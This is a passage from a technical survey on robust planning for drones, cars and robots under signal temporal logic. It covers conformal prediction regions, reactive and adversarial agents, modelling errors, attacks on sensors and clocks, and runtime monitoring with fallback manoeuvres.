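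With K calibration runs and an allowed failure probability δ, the method sorts the scores from smallest to largest and sets C to the one at position p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, rounded up as the brackets indicate. For 100 runs and δ = 5%, this gives 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, so C is the 96th smallest score. A new encounter's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among the others, so it is at most C with probability at least 96/101, or about 95.05%. The region for agent i at time τ is a ball of radius C × σ(τ, i) around the predicted position. If C = 1.2 and the scale σ ten seconds ahead is 3 metres, the radius is 3.6 metres.

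Using one score for the whole encounter saves a lot of data. At δ = 5%, the method needs at least 19 calibration runs. Separate regions for two agents at each of 50 time steps would split the 5% among 100 regions and need at least 1,999 runs. However, the 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 100 runs per set, about 1% of sets give regions that contain fewer than 89% of future paths.

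The planner then solves a bilevel program, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. The outer problem chooses the ego agent's commands. For every predicate and time step that the plan relies on, the inner problem finds the worst position y in the region:

min over y of μ(x, y) ≥ 0.

If the drones must stay at least 10 metres apart and the region's radius is 3.6 metres, the ego agent has to stay at least 13.6 metres from the predicted position. For other convex, differentiable predicates, Yu and colleagues replace the inner problem with its Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which are equations and inequalities that hold exactly at the minimum. This gives a single mixed-integer program, but the new constraints are non-convex, which makes it harder to solve. If every agent stays inside its regions, every predicate that the plan relies on holds, and so does the formula. The task therefore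 succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ.

When the system replans, a new prediction could rule out the plan already under way. To address this, Yu and colleagues calibrate a second set of regions that covers predictions made at every earlier step. A predicate then counts as safe at a given time if it holds throughout any one of the regions computed so far for that time. As long as the agents stay inside all of these regions, the old plan remains available.

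The experiments used δ = 15%, 500 calibration runs and 1,000 test runs. In one task, a heater had to keep a hall's temperature within 5 °C of the temperatures in two meeting rooms for an hour, while people in the rooms set their own temperatures. In the other, a robot had to follow a second robot around obstacles.

| Task and objective | Controller | Average ρ | Task completed | Total computation time |
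|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, least energy | open-loop | 0.15 | 95.5% | 0.15 s |
| Heating, least energy | replanning | 0.07 | 98.7% | 5.9 s |
| Heating, largest ρ | open-loop | 2.92 | 100% | 1.8 s |
| Heating, largest ρ | replanning | 2.80 | 96.4% | 147 s |
| Robot, least effort and speed | open-loop | 0.06 | 100% | 0.7 s |
| Robot, least effort and speed | replanning | 0.06 | 100% | 14.8 s |

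The percentages cover only runs in which the solver found an initial plan. It found one in almost every run, except when maximising ρ for the heater, where it failed in about 7% of runs. All the success rates exceed the required 85%, partly because an agent can leave its region without making the task fail. In the robot task, replanning took about 0.74 seconds for each one-second step, just fast enough for real time.

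Neither task included an agent that reacted to the controller. The people did not react to the hall's heater, and the leading robot did not react to the one behind it. A hostile agent would violate the assumption even more seriously, because it could study the regions and leave them on purpose. Recordings of non-hostile drones therefore provide no guarantee against it.

### When other agents react to the new policy

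The guarantee can fail even if nobody is hostile. Suppose the designer records pedestrians near a slow car and computes small regions from these recordings. The small regions let the planner drive the car faster and closer to pedestrians, who respond by stopping or jumping back. The new encounter then comes from a different distribution than the recorded ones, so its score is not equally likely to take each of the 101 positions. Recomputing the regions from new recordings changes the car's plan, which changes the pedestrians' behaviour again.

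Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this circle by enlarging the region before each change of plan. They assume a limit on how strongly the other agent can react. Let q be the radius that conformal prediction gives under the current plan, and let κ be the furthest the other agent's path can shift for each metre of change in the radius. The new radius must satisfy

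r_new ≥ q + κ × |r_new − r_old|.

If q is no larger than r_old and κ is below 1, the smallest solution for the new radius is (q + κ × r_old)/(1 + κ). With an old radius of 2 metres, q = 1 and κ = 0.5, the new radius is (1 + 1)/1.5 = 1.33 metres. If q is still 1 under the new plan, the next radius is 1.11 metres. The system becomes less cautious in small steps, and each plan keeps the chosen safety probability, with high confidence in the calibration data.

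In the first simulation, a pedestrian moved away from an approaching car, but the predictor ignored this reaction. With the correction, the radius settled near 0.78 and maintained the target coverage of 90%. With a single calibration at the start, the radius was about 0.54, and the region almost never contained the pedestrian's whole path. Recalibrating each round without the correction also brought coverage close to zero in the early rounds, but coverage recovered once the radius settled.

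The second simulation put an ego quadcopter among five others. The corrected radius fell from 8 metres to about 1 in five rounds, and the ego quadcopter made better progress towards its goal. No method caused a collision, even those without the correction. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions during joint training, so they barely changed their behaviour. The simulation used κ = 0.6, which is low enough for the safety proof (κ below 1) but too high for the proof that the radius converges (κ below 1/3).

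The method also needs a first radius known to be safe and a reliable value of κ. People can violate the limit on reactions without malice. For example, a pedestrian who crosses if the car is doing 29 km/h but waits if it is doing 30 km/h reacts strongly to a tiny change. The theory allows any safety function of the whole trajectory, including −ρ, so STL tasks would fit it, but both simulations tested only separation.

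Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate repeatedly until the regions stop changing. They prove convergence if each round's change in behaviour causes a smaller change in the next round. The promised probability applies only after the process has settled. They compared this approach with a single calibration in simulated encounters between vehicles:

| Encounter | Calibration | Positions outside the region | Collisions | Successful runs |
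|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, limit 15% | once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two agents, limit 15% | repeated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two agents, limit 15% | repeated, predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% |
| Three agents, limit 10% | once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three agents, limit 10% | repeated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three agents, limit 10% | repeated, predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

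A single calibration was far too cautious with two agents, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three agents, all using prediction regions, a single calibration missed its limit by a factor of four. A designer therefore can't assume that ignoring reactions errs on the side of caution. Repeated calibration alone also slightly missed the limit with three agents, and its regions began to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds.

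*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses limits like κ on reactions for missions in which several agents compute their regions together. It also notes that AdaptNC, a method that adjusts regions during operation, controls only the long-run average error rate, so an average of 5% over 1,000 flights would allow 50 failures in a row. *When Environments Shift* (2026) also covers changes with other causes, such as heavier traffic, poor visibility or different social norms.

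### When the opponent makes mistakes

A policy can do better against a harmless opponent without assuming in advance that the opponent is harmless. Suppose the corridor leaves a margin of 3 metres, and a detour around it takes 50 seconds and leaves a margin of 1 metre. The ego agent can wait at the entrance for up to 10 seconds and still complete the detour by second 60. If the other drone flies too far away to return in time, the ego agent takes the corridor and gets ρ = 3. Otherwise it takes the detour and gets ρ = 1, the same as if it had set off immediately.

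Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, call a strategy adaptive if it secures the best possible worst-case result from every situation, including those that arise only if the opponent makes a mistake. They use a version of linear temporal logic with five truth values. For "always p", the values show whether p holds at every step, from some step onwards, infinitely often, at least once or never.

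In one example, a competent opponent can force the play into a loop where p holds at every second step, so the ego agent can guarantee only that p holds infinitely often. If the opponent makes a mistake, the ego agent can reach a place where p holds forever. An ordinary winning strategy may ignore this chance and return to the start, which still secures the original guarantee, while an adaptive strategy takes the chance. Each mistake raises the guaranteed truth value by at least one level, so an opponent can make at most four mistakes.

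A strongly adaptive strategy also gives the opponent as many useful opportunities for mistakes as possible. It would wait at the corridor entrance instead of starting the detour at once. Nayak and colleagues prove that adaptive strategies always exist in their games, but strongly adaptive ones sometimes don't. Finding either kind is 2EXPTIME-complete, as is ordinary synthesis for linear temporal logic.

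Their results apply to finite graphs without deadlines. For STL, a reachability value function can provide much of the same benefit, because it contains the best worst-case ρ from every state. When the opponent makes a mistake, the value rises, and a policy that keeps maximising it preserves the gain. A Nash equilibrium doesn't ensure this, because an equilibrium policy may play badly in situations that a competent opponent never allows. Policies trained by self-play may need extra training that starts from such situations.

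### When all agents share an objective

In 2023, Vande Kamp and colleagues formulated STL tasks for several agents as a potential game, assuming that each agent's payoff aligns with a global objective. In the simplest kind of potential game, whenever one agent changes its plan, its payoff changes by exactly as much as a shared function P. A set of plans that maximises P is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

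*Strategic Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Domains* (2023) shows how to find an equilibrium in a broader class of potential games, with constraints on states and actions, by solving a single optimal control problem instead of searching for mutual best responses. It finds that, under mild assumptions, interactions between two agents always have the required structure. The two-gate game can't have this structure, because every finite potential game has an equilibrium without randomisation and the two-gate game does not.

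A shared objective doesn't ensure that agents coordinate. Suppose two drones meet at a crossing and both receive +1 if exactly one goes first, −0.5 if both wait and −1 if both go. There are two equally good equilibria, one for each drone going first. If each drone computes the equilibrium in which it goes first, they collide. They need a rule or a message to select the same equilibrium. In *A Differential Game Framework for Multi-Agent Coordination under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, a central planner handles tasks that need no coordination, and the agents resolve conflicts over shared tasks locally through a sequence of games.

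### Choosing an assumption for each requirement

A designer can make different assumptions about the other agents for different parts of the formula. In the corridor, the ego agent can keep its distance under worst-case assumptions and rely on the other drone's announced goal only to meet the deadline. A safety filter can reject any command that would put the separation rule at risk. If the other drone stays in the corridor, the parcel arrives late, but the drones don't collide.

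| Assumption | Guarantee | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's dynamics and commands are known, but not its policy | Best worst-case ρ | The best worst case may still be failure, even if the real opponent is harmless |
| The follower reads the plan, pursues a known goal and has a known fallback | The task succeeds for every response the model allows | The follower has another goal, misses the announcement or interferes after giving up |
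| Agents behave as in past recordings, whatever the ego agent does | The task succeeds with a chosen probability | Agents react to the new policy or are hostile |
| Agents' reactions to a change of plan stay within a known limit | The chosen probability holds after every update, with high confidence | A small change of plan triggers a large reaction |
| Repeated recalibration converges | The chosen probability holds after convergence | The regions keep changing, or the system relies on them too early |
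| The opponent may make mistakes, but need not | Worst-case result, with a better guarantee after each mistake | A competent opponent allows no improvement |
| All agents' payoffs align with one objective | No agent gains by changing its plan alone | Agents select different equilibria, or one has another objective |

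## Which modelling errors can void the guarantee?

A worst-case guarantee covers only the opponents, movements and observations in the designer's model. If the real encounter falls outside the model, the proof is still correct but no longer applies. The opponent may be faster than the designer assumed, a sensor or clock may be wrong, the vehicle may handle differently from its simulation, or the formula may leave out a hazard. Extra margins can absorb many of these errors, but each margin relies on an assumed limit on the size of the error, which could also be wrong.

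### An opponent stronger than assumed

Designers usually choose a limit on the disturbance before looking for a policy. Tumova and colleagues explain that, for underwater vehicles in ocean currents, no plan may exist if the assumed limit is too high, and the vehicle may fail catastrophically if it is too low. A designer can instead calculate the strongest current the vehicle can withstand, then decide whether to launch it in today's conditions.

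*Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets* estimates the largest disturbance a controller can withstand. In its example, a vehicle must stay in a region from second 7 to second 8. One path arrives early and goes deep into the region, so it has a large ρ, but it exposes more of the vehicle's surface to a current that pushes it towards a rock. Another path has a smaller ρ but withstands a stronger current, because ρ measures how far a finished path could shift, not how strong a disturbance the controller can resist. The method tries decreasing disturbance limits and uses reachability analysis to look for a controller that works. The limit it finds may be below the true maximum but never above it. The method doesn't cover nested temporal operators.

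For linear systems, the calculation needs no grid. *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2025) defines a system's resilience as the largest disturbance it can tolerate. In the paper's example, a robot's next position is the sum of its current position, a command and a disturbance of at most μ along each axis. The robot must be in one region at step 2 and in another from step 4 to step 6.

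With an open-loop plan, disturbances of up to μ per step add up, so the robot can be 6μ off course by step 6. The second region is 0.55 high, which leaves 0.275 on either side of its middle. The plan therefore works only if 6μ ≤ 0.275, or μ ≤ 0.0458. *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2026) gets the same number from a linear program. It uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, to replace the requirement that the plan work for every disturbance with a finite list of conditions.

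Feedback raises the limit to 0.0686 if the controller applies the same linear rule u = α₁x + α₂ at every step. A controller with a different target for each step can cancel all earlier disturbances, so only the latest one matters. It tolerates disturbances of up to 0.275, four times as much. No policy can do better, because none can correct a disturbance before it happens. This controller also needs commands of at most 0.8, whereas Ait Si and colleagues report that the single linear rule needs 1.001 to reach its limit. A low resilience may therefore result from a poor choice of controller rather than a weak vehicle.

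Guarantees for nonlinear systems are usually weaker. In a cruise-control example, Ait Si and colleagues draw 500 random disturbance sequences and find one controller for all of them. This gives 99% confidence that a new random sequence has at most a 4.6% probability of breaking the requirement.

As with Monte Carlo planning, this figure doesn't limit how often an opponent can succeed. Suppose a controller fails only if the disturbance exceeds 80% of its limit in one particular direction for four steps in a row. Uniformly random disturbances cause this once in 10,000 runs, so a sample of 500 will probably miss it, but an opponent that can choose the disturbance can cause it every time.

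*Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) gives a deterministic margin for nonlinear systems. The method divides the state space into finitely many cells and computes a controller for them. For each cell and command, it measures how far the next state could shift without leaving the set of cells that the controller relies on. If every possible next state is at least 0.2 metres inside that set, the margin there is 0.2 metres. The method covers safety, reaching a goal, staying there and returning to it repeatedly, but not deadlines. It has the same size limits as other grid-based methods.

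### What happens between samples

A formula that a computer checks only at sample times can fail between them. Suppose two drones must stay at least 0.4 metres apart but are flying straight at each other with a closing speed of 10 metres per second. If the computer checks every 0.1 seconds, the drones move 1 metre relative to each other between checks. They could be 0.5 metres apart at one sample, and at the next they would have swapped sides and be 0.5 metres apart again. Both samples satisfy the rule, but the drones collide halfway between them.

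Requiring a larger separation at the samples closes this gap. Every instant is within 0.05 seconds of a sample, and the distance between the drones can shrink by at most 0.5 metres in that time. If the drones are at least 0.9 metres apart at every sample, they are at least 0.4 metres apart at every instant. For other predicates, the extra margin is half the step length times the fastest rate at which the predicate's value can change.

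At larger distances, a much smaller margin is enough. Suppose the drones must stay 10 metres apart and their relative speed is at most 10 metres per second. If they pass in straight lines and are exactly 10 metres apart at two successive samples, the smallest distance between them is √(10² − 0.5²) = 9.987 metres. If their relative acceleration is at most 6 metres per second squared, their relative path can stray from a straight line by at most 6 × 0.1²/8 = 0.0075 metres. A margin of 2 centimetres covers both effects.

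Sampling has the opposite effect on "eventually". A drone may cross its goal region between two samples, so the check reports a failure even though the drone reached the goal. This error is safe but can rule out good plans.

Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*, avoid relying on samples alone by adding variables to the dynamics that track the formula in continuous time. Earlier methods had done this for "always". A simple version uses a variable y that starts at 0 and changes at the rate

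dy/dt = (min{0, μ(x(t))})².

The variable y increases whenever the predicate is negative and never falls, so if y is still 0 at the end, the predicate has held throughout. Uzun and Açıkmeşe build similar variables for "eventually" and "until" and test the method on a simulated quadrotor.

The result still depends on numerical accuracy. If two drones are 0.2 metres too close for 0.05 seconds, y rises by 0.2² × 0.05 = 0.002, which a solver with a tolerance of 0.01 would treat as zero. The method also plans for a single system with known dynamics. With an opponent, y would have to stay at 0 for every sequence the opponent could choose, so the designer would still need one of the worst-case methods.

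### Noisy sensors, false positions and attacked clocks

If the designer knows how large a sensor error or delay can be, they can add a safety margin to cover it. Suppose the opponent's measured position may be wrong by up to 2 metres and is 0.3 seconds old. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the true gap may be up to 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 metres smaller than the measured one. To stay at least 10 metres away, the ego agent has to keep a measured gap of at least 15 metres.

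If the noise is random, the ego agent can plan with a probability distribution over its own position. Tumova and colleagues describe a robot whose sensors work well in light areas and badly in dark ones. When the formula limits the risk of entering a forbidden region, the best plan takes the robot through light areas, where it can locate itself. Another formula makes it wait in one region until its uncertainty falls below a threshold.

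An opponent that can falsify measurements is more dangerous. In the two-gate game, a sensor that showed the covered gate raised the value from an average of 0.2 to a guaranteed +1. But if the opponent controls the sensor's output, it can cover one gate and report the other. An ego agent that trusts the sensor then gets −1 every time, so it would do better to ignore it and choose at random.

Attacks on actuators are easier to include in the game, because the attacker's signal affects the motion as any other opponent command does. Attacks on clocks make the ego agent misjudge its remaining time. A drone whose clock is 5 seconds slow may plan to land at second 298 but land at second 303, after its deadline. If the clock error is at most κ, the designer can replace eventually[a,b] with eventually[a+κ,b−κ] and always[a,b] with always[a−κ,b+κ].

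*Robust Satisfaction of Metric Interval Temporal Logic Objectives in Adversarial Environments* (Niu, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) studies both kinds of attack on a simulated traffic network with five intersections and twelve roads. A control centre sets the traffic lights. An attacker can change the centre's signals and the time stamps on its vehicle counts. The attacker knows the centre's policy but not the random choice the centre makes at each step. The centre must bring the number of vehicles below 10 on one, two or three roads within six time units.

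The centre completed the one-road task with probability 1 when the attacker could only change the signals. When the attacker could also change the time stamps, the probabilities were 0.70 for one road, 0.69 for two and 0.44 for three. Two fixed light schedules never succeeded, because the attacker could predict and cancel every green light. These schedules are weak baselines, so the comparison mainly shows the danger of being predictable.

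The centre's controller keeps its own estimate of the time and switches to a different policy if it detects an attack. In *Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems to Satisfy Metric Interval Temporal Logic Objectives* (Niu, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2020), an alarm goes off when the estimated and reported times differ by more than 2 units. An attacker that keeps the difference within 2 units goes undetected, and the whole task in that test lasted only 5 units. A lower threshold would catch smaller attacks but could cause more false alarms, because travel times in the model are random.

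The 2023 model has 232 states, and computing the policy against both attacks took 12 minutes. A drone with continuous position and speed would need a much larger model.

### From simulation to hardware

A simulator's errors can be larger than the margin of a policy trained in it. A car travelling at 15 metres per second stops in 18.75 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. On a wet road, where it brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 28 metres. A policy that starts braking 20 metres from a stationary vehicle therefore stops in time at the higher braking rate but crashes on the wet road.

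The designer can treat such errors as part of the disturbance. After each step on the real vehicle, a program compares the measured state with the model's prediction, and the largest difference becomes the limit on the disturbance in the game. But this limit covers only the manoeuvres in the tests. An opponent may force the ego agent to turn or brake harder than it did in testing. The opponent may also affect the vehicle in ways the model omits. For example, a drone flying just above another pushes air down onto it and reduces its lift, but many models assume that each drone's commands affect only its own motion.

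*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes poor performance outside the training conditions and vulnerability to adversarial inputs as well-known weaknesses of neural-network robot policies. An opponent can exploit both weaknesses by steering the encounter into unfamiliar situations.

The two STLGame contests were simulated. Pasumarti et al. and Geles et al. raced real drones, but against opponents that were trying to win. A closer test of a worst-case policy would put it against a second drone or a human pilot whose only aim is to make it fail.

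### A formula that leaves something out

A policy can satisfy its formula and still do something the designer didn't want. The delivery formula requires the drone to be within 5 metres of the pad at some step, so a drone that flies over the pad at full speed without landing satisfies it. The separation rule ends at second 300, so the formula holds even if the two drones are then 10.5 metres apart and closing at 10 metres per second, though they may collide about a second later. The designer can fix the first problem by adding a speed limit near the pad and a minimum waiting time, and the second, as in replanning, by requiring the drone to end in a state from which it can stay safe.

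The units of the predicates can also distort ρ. Suppose a drone must stay at least 10 metres from its opponent and keep its heading within 0.2 radians (about 11.5 degrees) of the landing direction. On flight A, the drone gets as close as 10.25 metres to its opponent but has no heading error. On flight B, it stays 40 metres away but has a heading error of 0.1 radians.

| | Flight A | Flight B | Higher ρ |
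|---|---|---|---|
| Separation margin | 0.25 m | 30 m | |
| Heading margin | 0.2 rad (11.5°) | 0.1 rad (5.7°) | |
| ρ with the heading in radians | 0.2 | 0.1 | A |
| ρ with the heading in degrees | 0.25 | 5.7 | B |
| ρ after dividing by 5 m and 0.1 rad | 0.05 | 1 | B |

When heading is measured in radians, its margin cannot exceed 0.2, so separation beyond 10.2 metres does not increase ρ. Switching to degrees reverses the ranking of the two flights, although neither flight has changed.

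When the task fails, the predicate with the larger range dominates instead. A heading error can't exceed π, so the heading part never falls below 0.2 − 3.14 = −2.94, but a collision lowers the separation part to −10. An opponent that minimises ρ can therefore lower it much further by causing a collision than by spoiling the drone's heading. Self-play may then produce mostly collision attacks and give the ego policy little practice against heading attacks.

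The designer can divide each predicate by a margin that is comfortable in practice, such as 5 metres or 0.1 radians. Dividing by a positive number keeps the sign, so this doesn't change whether the formula holds. It does change the minimax policy for expected ρ, so the scales are part of the specification and the designer should report them. Tumova and colleagues also mention weighted STL, which lets a designer prioritise some parts of a formula over others.

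Only the smallest term of a minimum contributes to the gradient that a gradient-based optimiser uses, so Uzun and Açıkmeşe use a smooth version of ρ that spreads the gradient over several terms. This version can still give too much weight to a predicate with large units, so the designer still needs to scale the predicates.

### More than one opponent

A policy that can handle each opponent separately may fail against two together. In a corridor, a drone can back away from an opponent in front or move forward to escape one behind, but it can't do both. A designer who analyses each pair of drones and takes the smallest value would wrongly conclude that the drone is safe.

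The safe approach is to treat all opponents as one player that controls every opposing vehicle. Yang and colleagues do this with a two-player game between the ego agents and all other agents. The game assumes that the opponents coordinate perfectly, so it is cautious if they act independently. It still requires a limit on the number of opponents. If the model omits a drone, the state doesn't include that drone's position, so the policy can't react to it.

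The state also grows with each opponent. For simple cars described by relative position and heading, the grid grows from 10⁶ cells with one opponent to 10¹² with two and 10¹⁸ with three. The mixed-integer planning problem grows more slowly. In the 50-step example, each opponent adds 200 binary variables to the basic encoding, but each variable can make the search harder.

A team of ego agents has to coordinate its random choices. Suppose two ego drones must pass through the same gate, and their opponent can cover one of two gates. If the drones toss one coin before take-off and both follow the result, they succeed half the time. If each drone tosses its own coin, both choose the open gate only a quarter of the time, and no other probabilities for independent choices give a better worst case. Likewise, a team that uses a mixture of policies from fictitious play must agree on which stored policy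 to follow and keep the choice secret. If the drones also need to share observations during the flight, the opponent may be able to jam their radio link.

### Runtime monitoring and fallback manoeuvres

A runtime monitor is a program that checks during the encounter whether the task is still possible and whether the designer's assumptions still hold. Some failures are easy to predict. If a drone with a top speed of 20 metres per second is 1,000 metres from the pad with 40 seconds left, it can cover only 800 metres, so the monitor can already report that it will miss the deadline.

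A false assumption about the opponent takes longer to detect. Suppose the designer assumed a maximum acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, but the opponent accelerates at 5. The ego agent can measure the opponent's position to within 5 centimetres and estimates its acceleration from three positions, h seconds apart. The error in this estimate can be as large as 4 × 0.05/h². At h = 0.1, that is 20 metres per second squared, far too large to tell 5 from 3. To distinguish them reliably without false alarms, the agent needs an error below 1, so h must be at least 0.45 seconds and the measurement takes about 0.9 seconds. By then, the opponent may be 0.8 metres further along and 1.8 metres per second faster than the designer assumed possible.

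The ego agent therefore needs a fallback manoeuvre that still works after this delay. The designer can compute a policy for the full task that assumes the opponent's acceleration is at most 3, and a policy for a simpler safety task that assumes it is at most 5. A safety filter then keeps the drone in states from which it could still climb away or brake in time if the alarm went off 0.9 seconds late. If the opponent exceeds the limit of 3, the drone abandons the delivery and stays clear of the opponent. This restores the safety guarantee for accelerations up to 5, but not the guarantee of meeting the deadline. An opponent that can accelerate at 8 could still defeat the fallback.

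Monitoring doesn't help with every modelling error. A monitor that uses the same falsified position data as the policy may fail to detect the error, so it needs an independent sensor or clock. If the formula omits a power line, a monitor that checks only this formula won't report that the drone is about to hit the line. Some vehicles also lack a simple safe state. A car can stop, although it may end up in another vehicle's path. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. It might instead circle in reserved airspace, which is safe only if the opponent stays out.
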